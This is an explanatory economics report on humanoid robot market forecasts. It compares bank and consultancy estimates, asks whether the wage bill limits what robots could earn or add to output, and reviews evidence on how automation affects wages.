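The same report puts the medium-term opportunity at $3.8 to $5.4 trillion. This is the total pay in five groups of industries, the largest being health care at $1.3 to $2.0 trillion. The worker counts are close to total employment in those industries, so the figure seems to include the pay of surgeons and office managers. The medium-term estimate is about three times the first one, mainly because it covers more people's pay.

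Sparenblek and colleagues then compare their wage estimates with the car industry. The world builds 96.4 million vehicles a year. If robot makers sold that many humanoids at $20,000 each, they would take in $1.9 trillion a year. That is close to the bank's first wage estimate, but the agreement means little because the wage estimate covers American pay and the $1.9 trillion is worldwide hardware sales.

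### Starting from robots

Du and Isayama (2024), in the Goldman Sachs report *Humanoid Robot*, forecast that makers would ship 1.4 million humanoids worth $38 billion in 2035. As a check, they calculated how many robots it would take to replace 5%, 10% or 15% of workers in car manufacturing and four kinds of dangerous work: coal mining, hazardous chemicals, nuclear reactor maintenance and disaster rescue.

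The table rebuilds the forecast from those jobs. The number of jobs follows from Goldman's results, and the growth rate comes from its shipment forecasts for 2030 and 2035. The price is $38 billion divided by 1.4 million.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the five kinds of work | – | 23 million |
| Share that robots take over | 15% | 3.4 million jobs |
| Workers replaced per robot | One | 3.4 million robots in use |
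| Robot life and growth | Five years, with shipments growing 40% a year | 1.21 million robots sold in 2035 |
| Average price | $27,100 | $33 billion |

The result is reasonably close to the published $38 billion. Nearly half of these robots would work in coal mines and most of the others in car factories, so the forecast depends on only a tiny part of the world's wage bill.

The number of workers each robot replaces is a less certain assumption. When Goldman calculates how soon a robot pays for itself, it assumes the robot is twice as productive as a person. Customers would then need one robot for every two workers, and the market would be $16 billion. If robots worked at half human speed, each job would need two, and the estimated market would be $66 billion, double the estimate for one robot per worker. Few employers would buy such slow robots, so anyone making a bottom-up forecast also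 has to check what each hour of work costs.

Macquarie expects humanoids to replace 3 to 4 million car assembly workers in rich countries first, according to *Taking a deeper look at humanoid robots* (2025). At $100,000 each, one robot per worker would cost $300 to $400 billion. But Macquarie assumes the robots work around the clock. Each could then cover about four 40-hour jobs, which would reduce the cost to between $75 billion and $100 billion.

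Sales also depend on growth, because they are highest relative to the number of robots in use while customers are still buying their first ones. If the number of robots in Goldman's five kinds of work levelled off at 3.4 million, makers would sell only replacements. If each robot lasted five years, they would sell about 690,000 a year, worth $19 billion.

In August 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for 2035 to 6.5 million robots and $138 billion, 龙 reports in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. Forecast shipments rose to 4.6 times the earlier figure, but their value rose to only 3.6 times because the implied average price fell to about $21,000. The bank's first forecast, made about a year before its 2024 report, was at least $6 billion in 10 to 15 years. The new estimate, made less than four years after the first, is 23 times that amount.

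### The main forecasts compared

Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) also starts from robots and gives a baseline and an optimistic scenario. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts the number of robots but gives no dollar total. The research firm Interact Analysis has the lowest forecast, reported in Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035*.

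Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2050 was $4.7 trillion in *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025). A year later, the estimate was $7.5 trillion in CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). The highest hardware figure for humanoids comes from the Canadian bank RBC, in *RBC flags $12 trillion opportunity as humanoid robots advance* (2025).

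| Forecaster | Year | Robots | Dollars | What the dollars count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis, May 2026 | 2035 | 0.7 million sold | $15 billion | Yearly sales |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2035 | 6.5 million sold | $138 billion | Yearly sales |
| Bank of America, March 2026 | 2035 | 10 million sold | – | – |
| Roland Berger, 2026 | 2035 | 10 to 30 million sold | $300 to $750 billion | Robot makers' yearly sales |
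| Roland Berger, 2026 | 2050 | 100 to 200 million sold | $2 to $4 trillion | Robot makers' yearly sales |
| Macquarie, April 2025 | 2050 | – | $1.7 trillion | Addressable market |
| Morgan Stanley, April 2025 | 2050 | 1 billion in use | $4.7 trillion | Yearly revenue |
| Morgan Stanley, May 2026 | 2050 | 1 billion in use | $7.5 trillion | Addressable market |
| Citi, November 2024 | 2050 | 650 million in use | $7 trillion | Market size, basis unclear |
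| RBC, December 2025 | 2050 | – | $9 trillion, plus $3 trillion | Hardware, plus software and services |
| Morgan Stanley, May 2025 | Today | None | $40 trillion | Everyone's yearly pay |

The three dollar forecasts for 2035 all count yearly sales, so they are the easiest to compare. They imply similar average prices, from about $21,000 to $30,000, but the highest total is 50 times the lowest. Almost all of that gap comes from differences in how many robots forecasters expect customers to buy.

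Different target years explain much of the remaining difference between forecasts. Goldman's $138 billion and Morgan Stanley's $4.7 trillion are for different years, and the two banks nearly agree about 2035. Morgan Stanley expected 13 million humanoids to be in use by then, and Goldman's new shipment forecasts imply about 17 million if robots last five years.

### What the dollars count

An addressable market can be far larger than the sales a forecaster expects. In 2025 Interact Analysis put the addressable market at 25 million robots and $2 trillion a year, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025). That is more than 130 times the $15 billion in sales the firm now expects for 2035.

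It can also be unclear whether a total means one year's sales or the value of all the robots in use. According to humanoid.guide's *RBC*, the bank expects robots to cost an average of about $25,000 each in 2050, so $9 trillion would buy 360 million. If customers bought that many every year and each robot lasted five years, about 1.8 billion would be in use. If the $9 trillion covers every robot in use, the number is 360 million, close to the 300 million that the Swiss bank UBS predicts (Erlichman, 2025, *The rise of the robots*).

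Citi's $7 trillion has the same problem. Divided among 650 million robots, it comes to about $11,000 each. But if the $7 trillion is one year's sales and owners replace a fifth of their robots each year, the price is about $54,000 per robot.

Forecasters also disagree about what to include besides the robots. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) states in one place that its $5 trillion forecast includes supply chains, repair and support, and in another that it excludes them. Jonas describes the figure as the value of the robots sold. The bank's later forecast of $7.5 trillion also assumes a billion robots, so the increase must come from higher prices, more frequent replacement or a broader definition of the market.

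Morgan Stanley forecasts an even larger $25 trillion in yearly hardware revenue by 2050, with services possibly bringing in twice as much, according to Ecuyer (2025), in *Ai*. This covers all robots that use AI, including driverless taxis and drones, so it is not a forecast of the humanoid market.

The wage bill leaves out unpaid housework, which matters more in some forecasts than in others. Morgan Stanley expects only 8% of the 1 billion humanoids it predicts for 2050 to be in homes. Bank of America expects households to have 62% of the 3 billion it predicts for 2060. If Bank of America is right, most of the demand for humanoids will be for work the wage bill doesn't count.

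### Which assumption matters most?

Morgan Stanley expects a humanoid robot in 2050 to sell for about $50,000 in rich countries and as little as $15,000 in poorer ones. If robots last five years, as Goldman assumes, owners of a billion robots would buy about 200 million replacements a year. At an average price of $23,500, they would spend $4.7 trillion a year, which matches the published figure.

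The number of robots in use would have to grow by about 34% a year to get from 13 million in 2035 to a billion in 2050. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Low case | High case | Yearly sales in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in robots in use after 2035 | 20% a year | 40% a year | $0.9 to $9.5 trillion |
| Average price | $15,000 | $50,000 | $3 to $10 trillion |
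| Robot life | Eight years | Three years | $2.9 to $7.8 trillion |

The growth assumption matters most, because a small difference compounds over 15 years. It also has the least evidence behind it, since it describes a period that starts nine years from now. Robots that wear out sooner make the calculated market larger, even though in practice they would make each hour of work more expensive and put buyers off. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use.

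Bank of America's forecast requires even faster growth. It expects yearly sales to rise by 43% in 2035, to 10 million, and 300 million humanoids to be in use by 2040. Even if no robot wore out, sales would have to grow by about 63% a year between 2035 and 2040 to reach that number.

The wage bill has little influence on any of these calculations, but it can be used to check whether the result is plausible. A $23,500 robot that lasts five years costs $4,700 a year before electricity, repairs and supervision, just under half of the $10,000 that Jonas uses for the average worker. The forecast therefore holds only if robots are productive enough to justify that cost even in countries where wages are low.

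### What forecasters have to gain

Banks that publish these forecasts can earn money from the industry's growth. Goldman and William Blair state in their reports that they do or seek to do business with the companies they cover. Goldman pays its analysts partly from its profits, which include investment banking fees, although Du certifies that her pay does not depend on the views in her report.

Several forecasts also include investment ideas. William Blair's report has a section on "Ways to Play Humanoid Robotics", and Goldman gave clients a list of companies that could benefit from its higher forecast. When Jonas asked whether investors could buy into humanoids yet, Zhong said it was not too early.

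Consultancies have a different interest. Roland Berger advises industrial companies, and in its study it urges robot makers, suppliers and factory owners to prepare for humanoids. Interact Analysis sells market research, but its forecast is much lower, so a commercial interest in the subject does not always lead to a high forecast.

The forecasts may still be right, but these interests are a reason to give a total for 2050 less weight than assumptions outsiders can check, such as prices and yearly shipments. A bank also loses little if its 2050 forecast is wrong, because few clients will remember it and the analysts may have moved on.

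### The case for long-range forecasts

Recent shipment forecasts have often been too low. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and, in June, to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Goldman also raised its worldwide forecast for 2026, from 51,000 to 75,000.

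Whether 75,000 is still too low depends on which shipment count is used. By TechNode's count, makers would have to ship almost three times as many robots in the second half of the year as in the first to reach it, but by the broader count of Chinese shipments, they are already ahead of the pace needed. Neither count measures how many of the robots do paid work.

In 2020 Jonas suggested that the rocket company SpaceX could be worth $175 billion, and by late 2025 it was preparing a share sale that could value it at up to $800 billion, Maliarenko recounts in *$25 trillion in revenue*. But one bold prediction that came true is weak evidence that an analyst is usually right, especially when it is the example people choose to remember.

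The car industry is better evidence for the high forecasts. It already builds almost 100 million complex machines a year, about as many as Roland Berger's baseline for humanoids in 2050. China made 34.5 million vehicles in 2025, although its car industry was small at the start of the century. Building humanoids on the scale of the global car industry is therefore possible in principle, if enough customers want them.

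Long-range forecasts are most useful for working out what growth would require. Sparenblek and colleagues calculate that a million humanoids would need 15 to 20 million planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion. That is about as many as the world now makes in a year for all uses. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a screw factory has to consider such numbers years in advance, even though the forecast may be wrong.

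Jonas himself warns of "a lot of false precision" in scenarios for 2050. Du and Isayama found that investors' expectations ranged from an eventual 200 million humanoids to none that would ever work. A single total doesn't show this range, so a forecast is more useful when it gives several scenarios and the number of robots, price and replacement rate assumed in each.

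## Is the wage bill an upper limit on what robots could earn or add?

The wage bill is not always an upper limit on robots' earnings. Robots that work for less than people will often earn less than the wages they replace, but they can earn more if lower prices lead customers to buy much more of the work, or if they do work that nobody pays for today. A forecast that multiplies the wage bill by a percentage leaves out both ways of earning more.

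### Wages displaced, robot revenue and extra output

Suppose a city's offices spend $100 million a year on window cleaning, all of it wages, and robots then clean the same windows for $20 million. The "size of the market" could mean any of these sums:

- Wages displaced: the $100 million that cleaners used to earn.
- Robot revenue: the $20 million that customers now pay the companies that make and run the robots.
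- Extra output: up to $80 million. The former cleaners can produce $100 million worth of something else, while building and running the robots uses up $20 million of resources.

The extra output depends on the cleaners finding other jobs that pay as much. If they stay unemployed, the offices still save $80 million, but the saving comes from the cleaners' lost pay. The robot's maker receives only part of the $20 million. For the $100,000 robot in the earlier example, the purchase price was little more than a third of the hourly cost.

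If the robots cost $100 million instead, they would displace the same amount of wages and earn five times as much, but add nothing to output. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive a general version of this result in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only after the switch, because machines improve faster than people do.

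They estimate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had never taken on more tasks than they did in 1950. That number depends on ChatGPT's judgment of which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If firms actually automated tasks half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people.

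At least one robot company distinguishes the wages robots could replace from the revenue they could earn. Trossen Robotics' *The Trillion-Dollar Market Hidden in Unautomated Human Labor* calls it "sloppy" to treat robotics revenue as a trillion-dollar market. The company starts with McKinsey's estimate that machines could technically do work worth $15 trillion in wages worldwide. It assigns half of this to small and medium-sized businesses and assumes that 20 to 40% of that half is repetitive physical work, leaving $1.5 to $3 trillion in wages. If robots did all of this work for a fifth of the cost and demand stayed the same, they would earn $300 to $600 billion.

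### What if customers buy more?

Demand rarely stays exactly the same when prices fall. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1%. If competition brings the price of window cleaning down to a fifth of its old level, and the elasticity is the same at every price, then:

robot revenue = $100 million × (1/5)^(1 − elasticity)

The last column of the table is the gain to customers. This is what they save on the cleaning they already bought, plus what the extra cleaning is worth to them beyond its price.

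| Price elasticity of demand | Amount of cleaning | Robot revenue | Gain to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | $20 million | $80 million |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | $45 million | $111 million |
| 1 | 5 times as much | $100 million | $161 million |
| 1.5 | 11 times as much | $224 million | $247 million |

Robots earn more than the cleaners did only if the elasticity is above one, but customers gain more than the old wage bill in every row except the top one. The wage bill is therefore a better guide to the most robots could earn than to the most they could add.

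An elasticity of 1.5 is implausible for window cleaning, because few people would want their windows cleaned eleven times as often. It is more plausible for services that most people would like but few can afford, such as a private driver. The elasticity can also fall as a service gets cheaper and customers get as much of it as they want.

Higher demand can create work for people as well as robots. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), citing the economist James Bessen, notes that automation can raise demand for labour if customers buy more as prices fall and the work still needs human skills.

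The price of computers has fallen enormously. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. Those owners still earn roughly twice as many dollars as in 2000 because the economy has grown. Robots could likewise become far more common, and their owners could earn more each year while receiving a smaller share of income.

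### When wages are only part of the cost

Most services also need materials, buildings or energy, which robots do not make cheaper. Suppose a restaurant meal costs $100, of which $50 is wages and $50 is ingredients and rent. Robots that do the staff's work for a fifth of the wages cut the price to $60.

If the price elasticity of demand is one, customers keep spending the same total, so they buy 1.67 meals for every one they bought before. Each meal includes $10 of robot work, so robots earn about $17 instead of the $50 workers earned. Suppliers and landlords now receive $83, up from $50, because every extra meal needs the same ingredients and space.

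For the robots to earn $50, customers would have to buy five times as many meals when the price fell by only 40%. That would take an elasticity of more than three. Robots could earn somewhat more if they also saved on other costs, for example by wasting less food.

For work that people already do for pay, then, cheaper robots can't earn more than the current wage bill if the elasticity of demand is one or less. When labour is only part of the cost, this limit usually holds at higher elasticities too, but it fails if demand responds very strongly to price.

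### Who keeps the savings?

When companies compete, customers get the savings. If only one company could make window-cleaning robots, it could charge almost $100 million for work that cost it $20 million, because its customers' only alternative would be human cleaners. The table compares this company with a competitive industry. Profit here means what is left after all costs, counting a normal return on investment as a cost.

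| Price elasticity of demand | Revenue with competition | Profit with competition | Revenue of a single seller | Profit of a single seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | none | $100 million | $80 million |
| 1.5 | $224 million | none | $129 million | $86 million |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the single seller makes the most profit by charging 60% of the old price. It sells less than a competitive industry would, but keeps two thirds of its revenue as profit. A forecast of industry revenue is therefore a poor guide to what investors could earn.

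Patents can give a company this kind of power for a while, but a patent on one robot does not stop rivals from designing another. Several Chinese companies already sell humanoids, and wheeled robots and fixed arms compete for much of the same work. Profits may go instead to whoever controls a scarce part. The economist Chad Jones argues in a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that the scarce links in a chain of production earn the high returns. For humanoids, the scarce link could be a durable hand or the software that controls it.

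In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) studied US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that producers captured only a tiny fraction of the gains from new technology. The 2004 version of his study put the share at about 2.2%. Customers received most of the rest through lower prices. At that rate, innovators would keep less than $2 million of the $80 million saved on window cleaning.

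Nordhaus blames the 1990s bubble in technology shares on what he calls the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learned to make gold from lead would be wrong to value his future output at today's gold price, because the new gold would lower the price. Valuing robot work at today's wages is a similar mistake.

His estimate is an average over the whole economy, including many improvements that nobody could patent, so a successful robot maker could keep much more than 2.2%. It also covers only the years up to 2001, and several economists have since found that markups and profits rose. Even 2.2% would come to $44 billion a year if robots added $2 trillion a year to US output.

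### Why 10% more labour could mean 6% more output

The best argument for using labour's share is about output, not revenue. Under some conditions, labour's share equals the output elasticity of labour, the percentage by which output rises when labour input rises by 1%.

Consider an economy with 100 workers who each earn $60,000 and together produce $10 million worth of goods a year. Labour's share is 60%. Competing firms hire until one more worker would add only as much to the value of output as that worker costs. At that point:

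wage = value of the output that one more worker adds

One more worker therefore adds $60,000, which is 0.6% of output. That worker is also 1% of the workforce, so the output elasticity of labour is 0.6, the same as labour's share. In general, multiplying both sides of the equation by the number of workers and dividing by the value of total output gives:

labour's share = output elasticity of labour

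The usual version of this argument also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. The output elasticities of labour and capital then add up to one, so wages and payments for capital account for all income, leaving no pure profit.

Adding ten robots that can each do everything a worker does raises labour input by 10%, so output rises by about 6%, or $600,000. In the United States, with a GDP of about $33 trillion, the same calculation gives about $2 trillion a year. These gains are before subtracting the cost of the robots. If each robot costs half as much as a worker, the net gain is about 3% of output.

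Economists often use labour's share in this way. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* describes growth accounting, which requires labour's share to estimate how much labour, capital and technology each contribute to growth. Jones and Tonetti also assume that labour's share equals its output elasticity. In their data, labour received an average of 65% of US business income between 1950 and 2023, so 10% more labour would raise output by 6.5%.

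Brett Adcock's "half of GDP" therefore makes sense, but not in the way he means it. If half of income pays for work, a small percentage increase in the amount of work raises output by half that percentage.

### What happens with many more robots?

The 6% rule is accurate only for small changes. As the number of robots grows, each has less land, equipment and building space to work with, so each new robot adds less than the one before.

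The table assumes that everything except robots stays fixed and that labour starts with 60% of income. The results depend on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Robots count as labour here because they do the same work as people. Amounts are percentages of GDP before the robots arrived.

| Robots per ten workers | Extra output, elasticity 1 | Extra output, elasticity 0.5 | Robot earnings, elasticity 1 | Robot earnings, elasticity 0.5 |
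|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 52% | 43% | 45% | 31% |
| 90 | 298% | 117% | 215% | 26% |

Multiplying by 0.6 would predict 60% more output in the middle row and 540% more in the last. At an elasticity of 0.5, robots' total earnings peak at about 38% of the original GDP, below the 60% that people originally earned, and then fall because each extra robot lowers the rate paid for all of them. At an elasticity of one, robots' earnings pass 60% of the original GDP when there are about 14 robots for every ten workers, and they keep rising.

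Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution for the United States are below one, which supports treating the wage bill as an upper limit. But those estimates come from an economy in which capital could not do everything that workers do, and the figures in the table are for a case in which the amount of other capital never changes.

Over several years, firms would build more workshops and warehouses for the robots to use. If everything else also grew by 10%, output would grow by 10% instead of 6%, although part of the gain would come from the extra investment. Land cannot grow in the same way, so if it receives 5% of income, 10% more of everything else raises output by about 9.5%.

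Markups also make labour's share a less reliable guide to output, because they lower the share without changing the output elasticity. In the earlier example, with a markup of 1.19, labour's share was 55% and the output elasticity was 0.65. Ten per cent more labour would then raise output by about 6.5%, rather than the 5.5% implied by labour's share. The fall in labour's share may therefore lead people to underestimate how much robots could add to output.

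### Weak links

The 6% rule also assumes that robots can do every task in the economy. If they can do only some, the rest may limit output. Jones and Tonetti call these remaining tasks weak links. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free dishwashing can't serve more meals unless it also has more cooks, food and tables.

They calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while nothing else changed. If *s* is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises to this multiple of its old level:

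(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the formula works like a job whose steps are done one after another. If a step that takes a fifth of the time becomes instant, the job takes four fifths as long, so workers can finish 25% more jobs in the same time. When σ is lower, the remaining steps limit output more. When σ reaches one, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited.

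Jones gives the example of software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti consider office work and other cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP. If machines did all of these tasks without limit, output would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3, and by half at a σ of 0.5.

The table applies their formula to the report's earlier upper limits on US pay for physical work, $28 and $20 per $100 of GDP.

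| Work that robots do in unlimited amounts | Extra output, σ = 0.3 | Extra output, σ = 0.5 | Extra output, σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that existing robots can do in some setting ($20) | 10% | 25% | 95% |
| All physical work ($28) | 15% | 39% | 168% |

If σ is 0.3, even free and unlimited robots would add less to output than people now earn for the same tasks, but if σ is 0.5 or higher, they would add more.

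These gains are too low if displaced workers find other jobs, because the formula assumes that the remaining tasks are unchanged. Suppose robots take over tasks that earn a third of all pay, and everyone who did them moves to the remaining tasks and does them equally well, so that those tasks have 50% more workers. The gain in the table's top row then rises from 10% to 29% at a σ of 0.3, and from 25% to 50% at 0.5, which means that much of the benefit of robots comes from the other work that displaced people do.

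Nobody has directly measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, at the low end of recent estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, because σ should be no higher than that elasticity. The falling income share of computers also suggests that σ is below one.

Weak links limit output less as fewer of them remain. If machines did 95% of tasks without limit and people still had to do the other 5%, output would rise to 3.6 times its old level at a σ of 0.3. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come faster than Jones expects. It predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Much of this disagreement is about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, which the formula cannot determine.

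Bottleneck tasks can also make today's wage bill too low an upper limit on what robots could earn or add. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which some physical tasks are bottlenecks. Output in that economy can grow without limit only if people or machines do ever more of these tasks, or if doing a little more of them becomes ever more valuable.

Suppose software did unlimited amounts of the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP, while physical work stayed as scarce as it is today. At a σ of 0.3, payments for physical work would rise from $28 to about $50 per $100 of the original GDP. The potential market for robots that could do this work would then be much larger than what physical workers earn now. But former office workers would probably move into physical jobs, which would make physical work less scarce and reduce the rise in payments.

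### Housework and care

Neither GDP nor the wage bill includes unpaid work at home, because there are no transactions to track, as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) explains. Statisticians estimate the value of this work from surveys of how people spend their time.

Unpaid housework in the United States was worth 16% of an extended GDP in 2024, according to *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026). The extended total includes the housework itself, so the share of ordinary GDP is higher, at about 19%, or roughly $5.5 trillion. Most of that is the value of people's time, and the rest is the use of cars, ovens and other equipment.

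The value of unpaid housework and care depends heavily on the wage that statisticians choose. *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (Bridgman, Craig and Kanal, 2022) uses the pay of household workers such as nannies. Americans did 300 billion hours of this unpaid work in 2019 and 308 billion in 2020, while household workers' pay rose from $10.93 to $12.71 an hour. The value therefore rose from about $3.3 trillion to $3.9 trillion, mostly because of the higher wage.

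The British estimate is much higher. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) puts the value of unpaid household services in 2023 at £1.7 trillion, or 61% of GDP. At least part of the gap probably comes from how the two countries measure housework, since British families are unlikely to do three times as much of it as American ones. The UK figure values many services at market prices, using taxi fares, for example, to value trips people drive themselves. It also counts unpaid childcare whenever a child is outside school or formal care, while the US figure counts only time when childcare is the main activity.

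Including other childcare makes a large difference. *Unseen Efforts* (2026) gives half weight to time spent looking after someone while doing something else. It values unpaid care for children and older people in the United States at $1 trillion a year, or more than $2.4 trillion when it uses higher wage rates.

Neither country's total measures the market for robots. The ONS counts an activity if a household could hire someone else to do it and be just as well off. That test is reasonable for laundry, but many parents would not want a robot to put their child to bed. The US figure also includes shopping and related travel.

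A family also saves no wages when a robot does its unpaid work. Most families could already hire a cleaner but choose not to, so an hour of their own time may be worth less to them than a cleaner's pay. In the earlier example, a $20,000 home robot cost about $11 for each hour of work it saved, before repairs, which is only slightly less than household workers earned in 2020. Many more families might buy a robot at $2 an hour, but even if robots did all 308 billion hours at that price, they would earn about $620 billion a year, less than a sixth of the official value of the time.

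### Work that is too expensive or dangerous today

The wage bill also leaves out work that nobody does because it costs too much. Suppose a farmer would pay up to $8 an hour to have weeds pulled by hand instead of spraying them, but workers cost $20, so the farmer hires no one to do it. If a robot could do it for $5 an hour, the farmer would start paying for work that isn't in today's wage bill.

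The elasticity formula cannot predict such sales, because it multiplies current spending, which is zero. It also cannot predict demand for robots in places where people cannot safely work, such as parts of a damaged nuclear reactor. Some of this demand could be large, but wage statistics don't measure it, so a robot maker would have to ask potential customers what they would pay.

### How automation changes the yardstick

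Automation also lowers the labour share that forecasters use to estimate how much work is left. If robots took over a tenth of all paid work at almost the same cost, a forecaster using the new share would estimate that the market was a tenth smaller, although customers would be paying as much as before for the same work.

Falling robot prices can push labour's share back up if the elasticity of substitution is below one. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that when tasks complement one another, the spread of machines to new tasks outweighs this effect, so capital's share rises.

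The two effects have been very large in the past. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had never taken on new tasks after 1950, capital's share of US business income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, because machines became so much better at the tasks they already did. The actual share was 42%. The labour share could therefore stay stable during rapid automation if robots became cheaper about as fast as they took over new work. To measure how much work robots have taken over, a forecaster needs to add up what customers pay for robots' work, since the labour share covers only workers' income.

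## Does automation raise or lower wages?

Automation can raise or lower wages. It tends to lower them when machines take over work but add little to output, and to raise them when the extra output makes the remaining human work more valuable. Industrial robots appear to have slightly lowered wages in the United States between 1990 and 2007. In Germany, robots hardly changed average earnings, but earnings fell a lot for workers who had to leave their employers.

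Labour's share alone cannot settle the question, because the wage also depends on how much people produce:

hourly wage = labour share × output per hour

If automation cuts labour's share by 5% and raises output per hour by 10%, the wage rises by 4.5%. If output per hour rises by only 2%, the wage falls by about 3%.

### The task model

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which treats production as a set of tasks, automation reduces the demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs and raises output, which increases the demand for labour in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect).

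Suppose 100 workers and some machines produce $10 million worth of goods a year. Production takes ten tasks, and each always receives a tenth of total spending. Workers do six of the tasks, so they earn $6 million, or $60,000 each. Robots then take over one of the six, and the workers who did it move to the other five. Labour's share falls from 60% to 50%.

- If output rises by 5%, to $10.5 million, workers earn $5.25 million in total and the wage falls to $52,500.
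- If output rises by 30%, to $13 million, workers earn $6.5 million and the wage rises to $65,000.

The wage stays the same if output rises by 20%. Whether output can rise that much depends on how cheaply robots do the task and how many machines the economy has. The table shows both. In the middle columns, the amount of machinery is fixed, so robots for the new task leave less equipment for the other tasks. In the last column, investors have built enough new machines that renting one costs the same as before automation.

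| Cost of a robot for the task, relative to a worker | Output with the same machinery | Wage with the same machinery | Wage after investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $10.5 million | $52,500 | $68,900 |
| A fifth | $11.5 million | $57,500 | $82,800 |
| A tenth | $12.3 million | $61,700 | $95,100 |

With a fixed amount of machinery, the wage rises only if the robots cost less than about 13% of what the workers cost. After enough investment, the wage rises in every row. Machines then cost no more than before, so competing firms bid up the price of labour, the only scarce input.

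The last column is optimistic because it assumes that workers are equally good at all the remaining tasks, that land is not scarce and that savers will pay for the extra machines. It also assumes that some tasks remain for people, so it does not cover full automation. But it shows why economists who use the same model can disagree about wages, since one may be thinking of the first few years and another of the next few decades.

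### So-so automation and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it displaces workers but hardly improves productivity. Self-checkout tills are an example, since customers do much of the work cashiers used to do.

The first humanoids to pay for themselves will probably be so-so automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly. This is because the gains come after firms switch to machines, as Jones and Tonetti showed. If a robot costs $28 an hour and a warehouse worker costs $30.50, an employer who replaces the worker saves only 8%.

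If displacement then lowered the warehouse worker's cost by 12.5%, to $26.70 an hour, as in the first row of the table, the $28 robot would no longer be worth buying. The wage bill that robot makers want to win therefore depends partly on how many robots they have already sold.

New tasks can offset some of the displacement. Suppose the firm in the example adds an eleventh task that people do, such as supervising the robots. If each of the eleven tasks receives an equal part of spending, labour's share is 6/11, or about 55%, instead of 50%. Output then has to rise by only 10% to restore the original wage.

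Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, show that creating new tasks in which labour has a comparative advantage always raises labour's share and the demand for labour. They call this the reinstatement effect. They attribute slower US employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement of labour by automation, especially in manufacturing, a weaker reinstatement effect, and slower productivity growth.

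These effects are inferred from industry-level data, because nobody keeps a record of which tasks firms automate. If an industry's labour share falls for some other reason, such as higher markups, the fall could therefore look like displacement. Studies of industrial robots avoid part of this problem by counting the machines.

### Industrial robots in the United States

The best-known robot study is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020). It compares US commuting zones, which are areas within which most people both live and work. Robot suppliers report their sales by country and industry, not by town, so the two economists had to predict how many robots each area would have:

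predicted robots per worker = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per worker in that industry nationally)

If the car industry adds 100 robots for every thousand workers nationally, an area where a fifth of workers make cars gets a predicted increase of 20 robots per thousand workers. The prediction uses national trends because a local boom could lead a factory to buy robots and raise wages at the same time. Comparing wages with local robot purchases would then make robots look better for workers than they are.

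For each additional robot per thousand workers, the share of the population with a job fell by 0.2 percentage points and wages fell by 0.42%, or about $250 a year for someone who earned $60,000. The areas most exposed to robots had followed similar trends to other areas before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already declining. The effect of robots was also distinct from that of other machines and technologies.

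Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* puts the employment effect at 3.3 workers per robot. This follows from the 0.2-point fall in the share of people with jobs for each robot added per thousand workers. If about 60% of people have jobs, a thousand workers correspond to roughly 1,670 people, and 0.2% of 1,670 is 3.3. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs, which implies around 120,000 robots. The effect per robot is large, but the total loss is a small part of US employment.

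The national figures are less certain than the local ones because comparing areas or industries misses any benefit they all share, such as cheaper cars. MIT Sloan reports that the effect within areas that use robots is larger than the national one. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues pointed out in *Adjusting to Robots* (2018) that economists need a model of the whole economy to estimate the national effect from the local one.

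The estimate also applies only to small changes. If it held for any number of robots, one robot for every worker would reduce wages by 420%, which is impossible. The estimate therefore cannot be used to predict wages in an economy with a hundred million humanoids.

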